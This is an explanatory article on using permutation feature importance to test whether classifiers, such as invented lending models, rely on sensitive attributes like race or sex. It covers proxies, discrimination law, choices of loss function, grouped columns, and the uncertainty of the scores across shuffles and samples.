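# Permutation feature importance as a test of whether a classifier relies on sensitive attributes

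## What the audit asks: use of an attribute, reliance on it, and unequal outcomes

Permutation feature importance measures how much a trained prediction model depends on one of its inputs. An analyst takes a table of records, shuffles the values in one column so that most of them land on the wrong rows, and runs the model again. If the predictions get much worse, the model was relying on that column for its accuracy. The analyst doesn't need to see inside the model, only to run it on records whose real outcomes are known. This makes the method attractive to outside auditors, some of whom use it to test whether lending, hiring or sentencing software bases its decisions on race, sex or age. But the claim that a model "uses race" can mean at least four different things, and whether the score can test it depends on which one the auditor means.

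### A lender and its 200 applicants

A lender wants to predict who will repay a loan. Its model is a classifier, a rule or program that takes in facts about a case and assigns the case to one of a fixed set of classes. Here the classes are "will repay" and "will default", and the lender approves applicants in the first class and declines those in the second. The facts are the model's inputs (also called features, variables or covariates), and each one fills a column of the table. This lender records income, district and group. Group stands for a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age whose influence on a decision is legally or morally suspect.

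A flexible enough model can more or less memorise its training records, so it can perform better on them than on new ones. Auditors therefore prefer held-out data, which are records with known outcomes that were not used in training. The lender's held-out data, invented for illustration, cover 200 people who all received loans, so every outcome is known.

| Income | Group | District | Applicants | Repaid |
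|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | North | 40 | 36 |
| High | A | South | 10 | 9 |
| High | B | North | 10 | 9 |
| High | B | South | 40 | 36 |
| Low | A | North | 40 | 32 |
| Low | A | South | 10 | 5 |
| Low | B | North | 10 | 5 |
| Low | B | South | 40 | 8 |

The auditor needs a loss to compare models, meaning a number that grows as predictions get worse. The simplest loss is the share of decisions that are wrong, either approvals of people who defaulted or refusals of people who repaid. A lender that approved all 200 people would be wrong about the 60 who defaulted, a loss of 30%.

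Four fifths of group A live in the north and four fifths of group B live in the south, so anyone who knows an applicant's district can usually guess their group correctly. District is therefore a proxy, an input that carries information about a sensitive attribute.

### Four questions that come apart

A list of the model's inputs shows whether it receives the attribute, which is the easiest thing to establish. The list doesn't show whether the model relies on the attribute, because a model can receive a column and ignore it.

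An auditor can go further and ask whether decisions change with the attribute. To test this, the auditor switches an applicant's record from group A to group B, leaves everything else the same, and checks whether the decision changes. This is the plainest sense of "using" an attribute, and it doesn't depend on outcomes such as whether the applicant repaid.

Permutation importance directly tests whether the model's accuracy depends on the attribute. Unlike a test of whether the model uses the attribute at all, it requires the actual outcomes, because the score is the increase in loss when the attribute's column is shuffled.

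Finally, outcomes may differ between groups. The group gap is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions, in this case approvals. The auditor can calculate it from only a list of decisions and each applicant's group, without knowing what went into the model.

Three decision rules show how far the answers can diverge on the same 200 people. The lender supplies all three columns to each.

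- The group rule approves everyone with a high income, plus low-income applicants in group A.
- The district rule approves everyone with a high income, plus low-income applicants in the north.
- The exclusion rule approves high-income applicants only if they belong to group A, and low-income applicants only if they live in the north.

| | Group rule | District rule | Exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
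| Receives group? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions that flip when group is switched | 100 of 200 | None | 100 of 200 |
| Loss | 18% | 18% | 38% |
| Does shuffling group raise the loss? | Yes, by two thirds | No | No, on average |
| Approval rate, A and B | 100% and 50% | 90% and 60% | 90% and 10% |
| Group gap | 50 points | 30 points | 80 points |

The group rule and the district rule are equally accurate, with 36 wrong decisions each. A permutation audit would flag the group rule and clear the district rule. Clearing the district rule is correct in that the group column has no effect on it, but group B still gets far fewer loans under it. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) uses the term direct influence for what an auditor measures by replacing an input with random noise and recording the drop in accuracy. It contrasts this with indirect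 influence, where an attribute affects the outcome through related inputs. Its example is redlining in American housing loans, where the decision process left out race but used the zip code, which is strongly linked to race in a segregated city.

The exclusion rule is the more disturbing case. It refuses every high-income applicant in group B because of their group, yet the permutation importance of group is zero. High-income applicants repay at the same 90% rate in both groups, so refusing all of those in group B loses as many good loans as refusing a random half of high-income applicants would. Shuffling the group column therefore changes which applicants are refused but not the expected number of mistakes. The rule's 38% loss is worse than the loss from approving everybody, which would give an auditor some warning but would not excuse the refusals. *Permutation feature importance*, a page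 in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, advises checking a model's predictive power on held-out data before computing any importances, because an input that scores low in a bad model may matter a great deal in a good one.

In group A, 82 of the 100 applicants repaid, compared with 58 of the 100 in group B. A lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would have a loss of zero and a group gap of 24 points. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the gap alone whether a model treats anyone differently because of group. The district rule's gap is 30 points, only 6 points more than the repayment records would produce by themselves. No calculation on this table can show whether those records are a fair standard.

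### Where the score comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the method in his 2001 paper *Random Forests*, which describes a classifier made of many decision trees that vote on each case. Each tree grows from a random sample of the training records, so the records left out of that sample, called "out-of-bag" records, can serve as held-out data for that tree. To measure how much a forest depended on a variable, Breiman shuffled that variable's values among each tree's out-of-bag records, ran the records down the tree, collected the votes, and reported the percentage rise in the error rate.

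One of Breiman's examples predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A new forest trained on that issue alone was wrong 4.3% of the time, about as good as a forest trained on all sixteen, so the high score matched the issue's value for prediction. In a set of diabetes records, however, the variable with the second-highest score added almost nothing to the variable with the highest. Error fell only from 29.7% to 29.4% when Breiman used both, because they carried some of the same information. A high score meant that that forest relied on the variable, but not that good prediction required it.

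In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) extended the idea from trees to any fixed prediction model and a broad range of losses. They use the term "model reliance" instead of importance to make clear that they are measuring how much a model depends on an input for its accuracy. They were partly motivated by concern that proprietary software used in American courtrooms to predict reoffending might rely on race, sex or proxies for them. The scikit-learn documentation similarly cautions that its version of the score reflects how important an input is to a particular model, not the input's predictive value by itself.

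Proposals for routine bias checks have since adopted the score. In *Towards a Framework for the Global Assessment of Sensitive Attribute Bias*, a 2023 workshop paper, Byrne, Caffrey and Le trained models to predict whether each of 113,617 people in the 2016 Irish census owned or rented a home. They started with occupation and age, added sex and ethnicity, then used permutation importance and three other techniques to see whether the sensitive attributes still mattered. They also predicted occupation from the other columns to check whether it was acting as a proxy. They found ethnicity to be a concern in both model types they tried, a random forest and a logistic regression.

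That finding is hard to weigh because the short paper prints no scores. The researchers also built the models themselves, so the study shows what a model could learn from Irish housing data and is not an audit of a system already making decisions about people. Byrne and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an attribute which remains important after such controls calls for "further analysis and rectification" before anyone deems the model legally compliant. Further analysis seems right, but rectification is a bigger step, because the score measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the attribute, and the legal test for discrimination does not depend on accuracy in the same way.

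### What discrimination law asks

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means deciding a case differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender refuses an applicant for being in group B. Disparate impact occurs when a facially neutral rule burdens one group more heavily without a legitimate justification. European Union law makes much the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers goods and services offered to the public, a neutral criterion that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Switching an applicant's group is most relevant to disparate treatment, while a disparate impact claim would start from the gap between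 groups. Permutation importance measures neither the effect of that switch nor the gap. It can provide evidence that a model uses an attribute, but the exclusion rule shows why a score of zero is not a defence against a discrimination claim.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, published a final rule on 22 April 2026 stating that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency had never taken that position in the nearly 50 years of the Act's implementation, and the rule took effect on 21 July. Under CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion is still unlawful if it functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed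 or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people by that characteristic. The official commentary still bars credit scoring systems from using any protected characteristic as a variable except age, which may not count against elderly applicants.

If group stands for race, the invented lender's group rule and exclusion rule are both prohibited under that commentary, and no permutation score is needed to show it. The district rule is harder to judge, because the lender would comply with the new federal credit rule unless it had chosen district in order to keep group B out, and the data do not record why it chose district.

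Other statutes still cover unequal effects. The CFPB itself notes that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the main federal laws on employment, age discrimination in employment, and housing, but has never ruled on whether the credit statute allows them. But a 2025 executive order set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", and *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission ended its own enforcement of such claims in August 2026.

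Several states are moving the other way. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026).

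The federal credit rule is also being challenged in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued the CFPB on 29 October. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, on behalf of one of the organisations representing them. It was the second such challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. An auditor who reported only what the current federal credit rule covers would leave out the group gap, which a state regulator or a court hearing a housing claim may well want to see.

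## Shuffling one column and scoring the model again

To measure reliance, an auditor needs a model they can run, held-out data and a loss function. The auditor never retrains or adjusts the model, so any change in its loss must come from the change in the data.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the held-out data and compute its loss. This is the original loss.
2. Shuffle the values in one column across the rows. Leave the other columns and the outcomes where they are.
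3. Run the same model on the altered table and compute the shuffled loss.
4. Subtract the original loss from the shuffled loss. The result is the column's permutation importance.
5. Restore the column and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the others.
6. Rank the columns from the highest importance to the lowest.

Shuffling a column preserves its overall mix of values. If 30% of the applicants were women before the shuffle, 30% of the rows still have that entry afterwards. Filling the whole column with a single value would remove the information but also change the mix. Shuffling breaks the link between each entry and the rest of its row, including both the other inputs and the outcome, as Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) point out in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*.

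The scikit-learn function works with scores that rise as predictions improve, such as accuracy, so it subtracts the shuffled score from the original one. It also repeats the shuffle several times and averages the results, because the result of a single shuffle depends on chance. Fisher and colleagues avoid this randomness by pairing each record with the column value of every other record in turn, which takes 999,000 predictions for 1,000 records. Their faster version divides the data in half and swaps the column between the halves. Molnar's book chapter *Permutation Feature Importance* recommends the full pairing only to people who need extremely accurate estimates.

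### A thousand loans

Suppose a second invented lender has 1,000 held-out records with only two inputs, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Column A holds the sensitive attribute, coded 0 or 1, with 500 people in each group. (The letter now names the column, not one of the groups.) Column P is a proxy, perhaps a district, and equals A for 90% of people. The outcome Y is 1 for someone who repaid and 0 for someone who defaulted, and it equals A for 80% of people. P is related to Y only through A, so among people with the same value of A, those with P = 1 and those with P = 0 repay equally often.

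| A | P | Applicants | Repaid (Y = 1) | Defaulted (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 450 | 360 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 90 | 360 |

Model 1 predicts that Y will equal A. It approves everyone coded 1, of whom 100 defaulted, and refuses everyone coded 0, of whom 100 repaid. That makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, a loss of 0.20.

The auditor shuffles column A. On average, half of the rows receive a different value, so 500 decisions flip. Of these, 400 change from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. The number of mistakes rises from 200 to 500, and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.50. The permutation importance of A is therefore 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

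Model 2 predicts that Y equals P. It makes 130 mistakes among people with P = 1 and 130 among those with P = 0, for a loss of 0.26. Model 2 does not use A, so shuffling A changes nothing and the importance of A is zero. Yet the model approves 90% of people with A = 1 and 10% of those with A = 0. Shuffling P flips 500 decisions, of which 370 had been right and 130 wrong. This adds a net 240 mistakes and again brings the loss to 0.50.

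| | Model 1 (follows A) | Model 2 (follows P) |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Loss with A shuffled | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Importance of A | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model reliance on A | 2.5 | 1 |
| Loss with P shuffled | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Importance of P | 0 | 0.24 |
| Model reliance on P | 1 | 1.92 |

### Difference or ratio

The rows for model reliance use the same two losses, but divide them instead of subtracting:

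- permutation importance = shuffled loss − original loss
- model reliance = shuffled loss ÷ original loss

For Model 1 and column A, the ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.20 = 2.5, so the model makes 2.5 times as many mistakes after the shuffle. A ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the column.

Fisher and colleagues chose the ratio so that scores would be comparable across problems with different outcome scales. If a model predicts the size of a loan and the auditor switches from dollars to cents, the average error and the difference between the two losses both become 100 times larger, but the ratio stays the same. Fisher and colleagues also find the difference harder to interpret, which is fair when the loss is measured in something like squared dollars. But when the loss is the share of wrong decisions, the difference is arguably easier to interpret than the ratio, since an importance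 of 0.30 means 30 more mistakes in every 100 decisions.

The ratio becomes unstable when the original loss is close to zero. If a model makes 2 mistakes on 200 records, and 6 after a shuffle, its reliance is 3. If the sample had contained only one of the 2 original mistakes, with the shuffled count unchanged, the reliance would be 6. With neither, the ratio would be undefined. Across the same three cases, the difference rises only from 2 percentage points to 2.5 and then 3. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is more stable when losses are small, and that its sampling error is easier to work out.

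A high original loss causes a different problem by capping the reliance. Since no model can be wrong more than 100% of the time, one with an original loss of 0.40 cannot have a reliance above 2.5, however heavily it uses the column. The simplest remedy is to publish both losses so readers can calculate whichever form they want.

### When shuffling improves the predictions

The ratio falls below 1, and the difference below 0, when shuffling a column lowers the model's loss. Suppose a lender's model uses column A backwards, approving everyone coded 0 and refusing everyone coded 1, and is wrong about 800 of the 1,000 people. Shuffling A lowers its loss from 0.80 to 0.50, so its reliance (the ratio) is 0.625 and its importance (the difference) is −0.30.

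Fisher and colleagues argue that such models are usually poor choices, because another model with a reliance of 1 will often predict at least as well. They imagine gradually changing the backward model's settings until it becomes the best model available, which has a reliance above 1. If reliance changes smoothly along the way, it must equal 1 at some point. If the loss is also convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no separate dips), the model at that point has a loss no higher than the backward model's. In the lending example, a model that approves everybody ignores A completely and has a loss of 0.50.

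The existence of a better model doesn't mean the lender is using it. A ratio slightly below 1 may be due to chance, as when a model makes some use of a column that carries no information and a particular shuffle happens to help. A ratio well below 1 on a sensitive attribute is more serious. The backward lender bases every decision on A even though this makes its decisions less accurate, as a lender acting on prejudice might. An auditor who looked only for large positive scores would find this column at the bottom of the list.

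### Training data or held-out data

An auditor with access to the training records could run the same steps on them instead of on held-out data. The result would sometimes be very different.

*Feature Importance*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's book, describes an extreme case in which a support vector machine, a flexible type of prediction model, is fitted to 200 records with 50 columns of random numbers. None of the columns can help predict new cases, but many look important on the training data because the model has memorised coincidences that shuffling destroys. On unseen data, the ratios are all close to 1.

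In *PFI*, a chapter of a seminar book from LMU Munich, Dankers ran a similar comparison with columns that did carry information. The models were gradient boosting machines, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. With a well-tuned model and four inputs, the ratios reached 2.4 on held-out data and 4 on training data. When Dankers tuned the model to overfit, the held-out ratios hardly changed but the training ratios spread much wider. The four inputs ranked in the same order every time, so the ranking alone would not have shown the difference.

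Dankers concludes that the choice between training and held-out data depends on whether the question is which inputs the model has learned to use or which ones improve its predictions on new cases. Most guidance favours held-out data, and Molnar now does so firmly, but there is some room for exceptions. Fisher and colleagues prove that if the class of possible models is constrained enough, a single limit on the error in measured reliance applies to every model in the class. This makes it feasible to train a model and measure its reliance on the same records.

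If one of the 50 random columns had been race, however, the model's predictions would still vary with race because of a coincidence in the training records, and real applicants would get different decisions as a result. The held-out ratio near 1 would show only that the model gained no accuracy from using race. So where an auditor can get both the training and held-out records, a high training score next to a held-out score near 1 is a reason to investigate further. The scikit-learn documentation treats the same pattern as a sign that the column may be causing the model to overfit. To find out which inputs a model uses, Molnar suggests measures that do not depend on errors, such as SHAP importance, which is based on how far each input moves the predictions. Switching the attribute in each record and counting the changed decisions would serve the same purpose, and an outside auditor can do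 it without the training data.

### Wrong decisions or wrong probabilities

Most classifiers calculate a probability and then compare it with a threshold. The share of wrong decisions depends only on which side of the threshold each probability falls. Gregorutti and colleagues note that when this share is the loss, a shuffle therefore has an effect, roughly speaking, only if it changes the predicted class.

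Suppose 95% of one group repay and 70% of another group of the same size. A model outputs those two probabilities, and the lender approves anyone above 50%. Everyone is therefore approved, and 17.5% of the decisions are wrong. Shuffling the group column changes the probability for half of the applicants on average, but every probability remains above 50%, so no decision changes and the importance of group is zero. If the auditor instead uses the squared distance between each probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), the average loss rises from 0.129 to 0.160, a reliance of 1.24. This reliance would matter a great deal if the lender also used the probabilities to set interest rates, because the second group would pay more for their loans.

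Even when decisions change, the size of the ratio depends on the loss. Suppose Model 1 outputs a probability of 0.8 for people coded 1 and 0.2 for people coded 0, with the same threshold of 50%. Its decisions stay the same, so its reliance on A is still 2.5 when measured by the share of wrong decisions. Its reliance is 2.13 by squared distance and 1.83 by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. With a more confident model, log loss can instead raise the ratio above the one for wrong decisions. In Molnar's example of predicting the sex of penguins, shuffling body mass multiplied the log loss by 15.4. Readers can compare two reliance figures only if they know that both were calculated with the same loss.

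Another reason not to rely on the error rate alone is that the outcome may be rare, as defaults often are. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013) explain in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests* that if only 5% of records belong to one class, a random forest can put every record in the other class and be wrong just 5% of the time. Even a forest that does predict the rare class will do so only for a very specific pattern of inputs. Shuffling a column seldom creates that pattern by chance, so records in the common class keep their correct predictions and the error rate barely changes.

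Janitza and colleagues propose replacing the error rate with the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of default to a randomly chosen person who defaulted than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. It gives both classes equal weight and uses the probabilities directly. The researchers simulated data with 15 informative columns and 50 columns of noise. With 500 records, 1% of them in the rare class, importances based on the error rate separated the informative columns from the noise no better than chance, but those based on the AUC still separated them to some extent. With balanced classes, the two measures performed about equally well. The simulations covered only random forests, but the mechanism should apply to any classifier that seldom predicts the rare class.

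The choice of measure can determine whether a sensitive attribute appears in the results at all. An example in the scikit-learn documentation fits a simple regression model to diabetes records and prints only the columns whose average importance is more than two standard deviations above zero. Sex is printed when the measure is squared error or R², the share of variation in the outcome that the model explains, but not when it is percentage error. The model, the records and the number of shuffles are the same in all three runs. An auditor who tried several measures and then picked one could therefore report either result, which is a good reason to choose the measure before running anything. The share of wrong decisions suits a lender that only approves or refuses applications, while a measure based on predicted probabilities makes more sense if the lender also uses them to set prices.

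### Several columns for one attribute

A table often stores one attribute in more than one column. Many models need numbers, so analysts use one-hot encoding to convert an attribute such as race into one column per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. Shuffling just one of these columns produces some rows that put a person in two categories or in none, and it leaves most of the information about race in place. In *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) list one-hot encoded categories among the cases where scores for single columns can mislead.

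Duplicate columns are a worse problem. Suppose a lender's file records sex in three columns, taken from a box on the application form, the applicant's title, and a field copied from an identity document. The three always match, and the model follows the majority value. If sex predicts repayment as well as column A does in the example of the thousand loans, the model's loss is 0.20. When the auditor shuffles any one column, the other two still form a majority, so no decision changes and each column has an importance of zero. If the auditor shuffles all three together, the loss rises to 0.50 and their joint importance is 0.30, the same as for Model 1.

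Au and colleagues define the grouped score like the ordinary one, as the loss after shuffling the group minus the original loss. The auditor must move the columns as a block, so that each row receives all its new entries from a single other row. This keeps the relationships inside the group intact, so nobody ends up with a female title and a male identity document.

Adding up the scores for single columns does not reliably measure what a group of columns contributes. *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* (2024), a study of bicycle traffic, explains that the model still has all the other columns while one is shuffled, so the sum can miss the group's contribution. In the example of the three sex columns, the sum is zero. The sum can also be too high. When a model uses two columns in combination, shuffling either one destroys the benefit of the combination, and Molnar points out that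 this benefit then counts towards both scores.

The columns in the block determine what the test measures. A test of race should include every column that encodes race. Adding sex gives a single score for both attributes, and a high score would not show which one was responsible. Adding district, a proxy for race, would test race and the proxy together. That test may be worth running, but it needs its own label.

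### Weak models and bare rankings

In the data on the thousand loans, column A is the best available predictor of repayment. A lender's model that approved all 1,000 applicants would still have a reliance of 1 on A, as it would on every other column. That result is correct for that model, but a better model can still rely on A, as Model 1 does with a reliance of 2.5.

The scores of less extreme models can be misleading in the same way. Suppose a model follows A for a randomly chosen tenth of applicants and tosses a coin for the rest. Its loss is 0.47, barely better than guessing, and shuffling A raises it to 0.50. The importance is therefore 0.03, a tenth of Model 1's. If this model were a pilot version, an auditor who approved the finished product because of the low score would have learned almost nothing about that product. Scores can also be too high. *Variable Importance Plots*, which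 introduces a software package for these scores, warns that unimportant inputs may appear relatively important because the methods depend so heavily on the accuracy of the fitted model.

Column A ranks first in both the coin-tossing model and Model 1, despite the tenfold difference in importance. A column's rank depends on the other columns in the list. A sensitive attribute can rank first because the other columns are useless, or it can come ninth out of ten, behind eight very strong columns, and still change the outcome for many applicants. Splitting another column into several, or combining several into one, can also move the attribute up or down without any change to the model. A regulator can therefore learn very little from a statement such as "race was only the ninth most important factor" unless it comes with the original loss and the shuffled loss.

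Neither the rank nor the score shows which group benefits. *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026), which applies the method to flight data, notes that permutation importance measures the strength of an association but not its direction. If the codes 0 and 1 were swapped in the lender's data, and Model 1 approved people coded 0 instead, the importance of A would still be 0.30. To find out whom the model favours, the auditor has to examine its decisions, for example by changing each applicant's entry from 0 to 1 and counting how many refusals become approvals.

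## How many shuffles to run and what spread to report

Model 1's importance of 0.30 is an average over every possible shuffle of column A. An auditor who shuffles the column once gets an estimate that varies randomly around that average, and on a table with few rows it can be far from 0.30.

### Why one shuffle is a random draw

In a held-out set of 100 records with the same proportions as the thousand loans, 50 people have A = 1 and 50 have A = 0. Fifty repaid and 50 defaulted, and Model 1 classifies 80 of them correctly. After a shuffle, its accuracy depends only on how many of the 50 people who repaid receive a 1. On average, 25 do. If 28 do, the remaining 22 people with a 1 are defaulters, and the other 28 defaulters receive a 0. The model is then right about 28 people in each group, so its accuracy is 56%. If 22 of the people who repaid receive a 1, its accuracy is 44%.

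The count has a standard deviation of about 2.5 people. Each extra person adds two correct decisions, so the shuffled accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.05. For a balanced table of n records and a model that follows one balanced yes-or-no column, the formula is:

- standard deviation of shuffled accuracy = 1 ÷ (2 × √(n − 1))

On 1,000 records this is about 0.016. The original loss is the same for every shuffle, so the importance varies as much as the shuffled accuracy. On the 100 records, about 7% of shuffles give an importance of at most 0.20 or at least 0.40.

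Averaging 30 shuffles gives a steadier figure. The standard deviation measures how far single shuffles fall from their average, and it stays near 0.05 however many the auditor runs. The standard error measures how far that average is likely to be from the average of infinitely many shuffles. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of shuffles, here 0.05 ÷ √30, or about 0.009. An auditor who reports "0.30 ± 0.05" should say whether 0.05 is the standard deviation or the standard error, since with 30 shuffles the two differ by a factor of more than five.

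### More shuffles or more people

The standard error of 0.009 leaves out the uncertainty about which 100 people are in the table. Another 100 applicants from the same population might include 76 whom Model 1 gets right, or 84. This adds an error of about √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, which more shuffling does not reduce.

| Records | Shuffles | Error from shuffling | Error from the sample of people | Combined |
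|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.009 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two errors. Ten shuffles of 100 records and one shuffle of 1,000 records both take 1,000 predictions on shuffled rows, but shuffling the larger table once gives less than half the error.

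In simulations, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023, *Confident Feature Ranking*) also found that the spread of the scores hardly changed as they added shuffles but fell as they added records. They used the formula that generated the data as their model, so training could not add noise.

In *FORTE*, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off between more shuffles and more records on a recommendation model at Pinterest with 381 groups of inputs. Using ten times as many records cut the typical standard deviation across shuffles by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2, close to the square root of ten. One shuffle of 150,000 records also agreed better with a benchmark ranking from 1.5 million records than ten shuffles of 15,000 did, on every measure they tried. They conclude that one shuffle is enough for ranking inputs at that scale, and suggest three to five for smaller samples. Their evidence doesn't show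 how accurate any one input's score is, which an auditor of race or sex needs to know.

### Averaging over every pair

An auditor can also remove the shuffle error completely by using the all-pairs method of Fisher and colleagues:

- shuffled loss = 1 ÷ (n(n − 1)) × the sum, over all pairs of different records i and j, of the loss for record j when it has i's value in the column

The 100 records make 9,900 such pairs. If each record could also be paired with itself, there would be 10,000 pairs and Model 1 would be wrong in 5,000 of them. The 100 self-pairings are the original records, with their 20 mistakes. Leaving them out gives 4,980 mistakes in 9,900 pairs, an error rate of 0.503.

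Ordinary shuffles average 0.500 on these records because a shuffle leaves, on average, one record with its own value, which pulls the result slightly towards the original loss. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) likens the average that includes records paired with their own values to a V-statistic. It notes that the version without those pairs, a U-statistic, is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero over repeated samples. The difference is tiny in practice and would be about 0.0003 on 1,000 records.

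Covering all those pairs takes far fewer predictions when the column holds only a few values, as columns for sensitive attributes often do. With A coded 0 or 1, each record has only two possible predictions. The auditor can run the model on the 1,000 records with A set to 1 and again with A set to 0, then weight each record's two losses by how many of the other records hold each value. This gives the exact result for all 999,000 pairs from 2,000 predictions. If the model always gives the same output for the same record, the auditor has little reason to shuffle a yes-or-no attribute.

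For columns with many values, such as age in days, Fisher and colleagues' swap between halves is more practical. On the 100 records, row 1 swaps values with row 51, row 2 with row 52, and so on. This is also unbiased and takes only as many predictions as one shuffle, but it is about as noisy.

It also depends on the rows being in random order. If the lender had sorted the 100 records by A, the swap would give every person the opposite value. Model 1's loss would rise to 0.80 and its measured importance would be 0.60, twice the correct value. Arun and colleagues note that tables in working systems are usually sorted by time or a storage key, so they randomise the order before sampling.

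### The sample of people and the training run

An audit's result can vary with the shuffle, which people are in the held-out data, and the training run that produced the model. Repeating the shuffle measures only the variation due to shuffling.

A bootstrap measures the variation due to which people were sampled. The auditor draws 100 whole records at random from the 100 available, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then computes the importance on this new table, using all pairs or many shuffles, without retraining the model, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

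Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, give a formula that needs no resampling. It starts from each record's own contribution, its average loss after shuffling minus its original loss. The 80 people Model 1 gets right each contribute 0.5, because half of the possible values of A would turn a correct decision into a mistake. The other 20 each contribute −0.5. The standard error is then:

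- √(sum of squared distances from the mean contribution ÷ (n(n − 1))) = √(16 ÷ 9,900) = 0.04

The mean is 0.30 and the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.38. This formula works only for losses that can be computed for each record separately, such as a wrong decision or a squared error. An auditor who uses the AUC, which compares pairs of people, can use the bootstrap instead.

Measuring the variation due to training requires retraining the model several times and recomputing the importance each time. Retraining on the same records with new random seeds shows how much the score depends on randomness in the training algorithm, though new seeds change nothing if the algorithm is deterministic. Resampling the training records as well includes variation from the choice of records, but the resampled sets overlap heavily, so the retrained models resemble one another more than models trained on fresh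 data would.

Molnar and colleagues tested how much this overlap matters. In simulations with 15 retrained models, 95% intervals that ignored it contained the expected importance only 21% to 68% of the time. A correction roughly multiplies the variance to make up for the overlap:

- corrected variance = (1 ÷ number of retrained models + test records ÷ training records) × variance of the scores across those models

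With 15 models, each trained on 63.2% of the records, the correction makes the interval about three times as wide. Coverage improved greatly, to between 59% and 99%, but stayed below 95% in most of the cases the researchers tried. Extra retraining made coverage worse because the intervals kept narrowing even though the data held no new information. The researchers recommend about 15 rounds of retraining.

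Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) have since built the same correction into *xplainfi*, a software package for importance scores, which displays a warning when someone uses fewer than 10 rounds. They distinguish an input's importance to one fixed model from its importance to a learning procedure. If an applicant complains about a refusal, the auditor needs the score for the model used in that decision, and the interval should leave out variation from retraining. The interval should include that variation if the lender retrains every month and wants to rely on January's audit in June.

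Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose condensing such instability into one number, 1 ÷ (1 + average change in the explanation). A reader would learn more from the scores themselves, because this number depends on the units used. A shift of 0.05 gives a reliability of 0.95, while the same shift written as 5 percentage points gives 0.17.

Missing values also add uncertainty, which matters for lenders whose files lack sex or race for some applicants. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, deleted up to 40% of the values in simulated data and filled the gaps in several ways. Filling each gap once generally made the intervals too narrow, because the analysis treated the filled-in values as if they had been observed. Filling the gaps many times and pooling the results usually brought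 coverage much closer to 95%. In a real wine dataset, replacing missing values with the column average led to a drastic underestimate of the importance of alcohol content, the strongest predictor. An auditor who filled in a sensitive attribute that way could underestimate how much a model relies on it.

### The diabetes example

The scikit-learn example in which sex appears under some measures and not others shows how easy it is to read too much into a standard deviation across shuffles. The model is a regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, and it explains 35.6% of the variation in the held-out outcomes. The code shuffles each column 30 times before it applies the two-standard-deviation rule.

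| Column | Mean fall in R² | Standard deviation across shuffles | Mean minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| s5 (a blood measurement) | 0.204 | 0.050 | 0.104 |
| Body mass index | 0.176 | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| Blood pressure | 0.088 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| Sex | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

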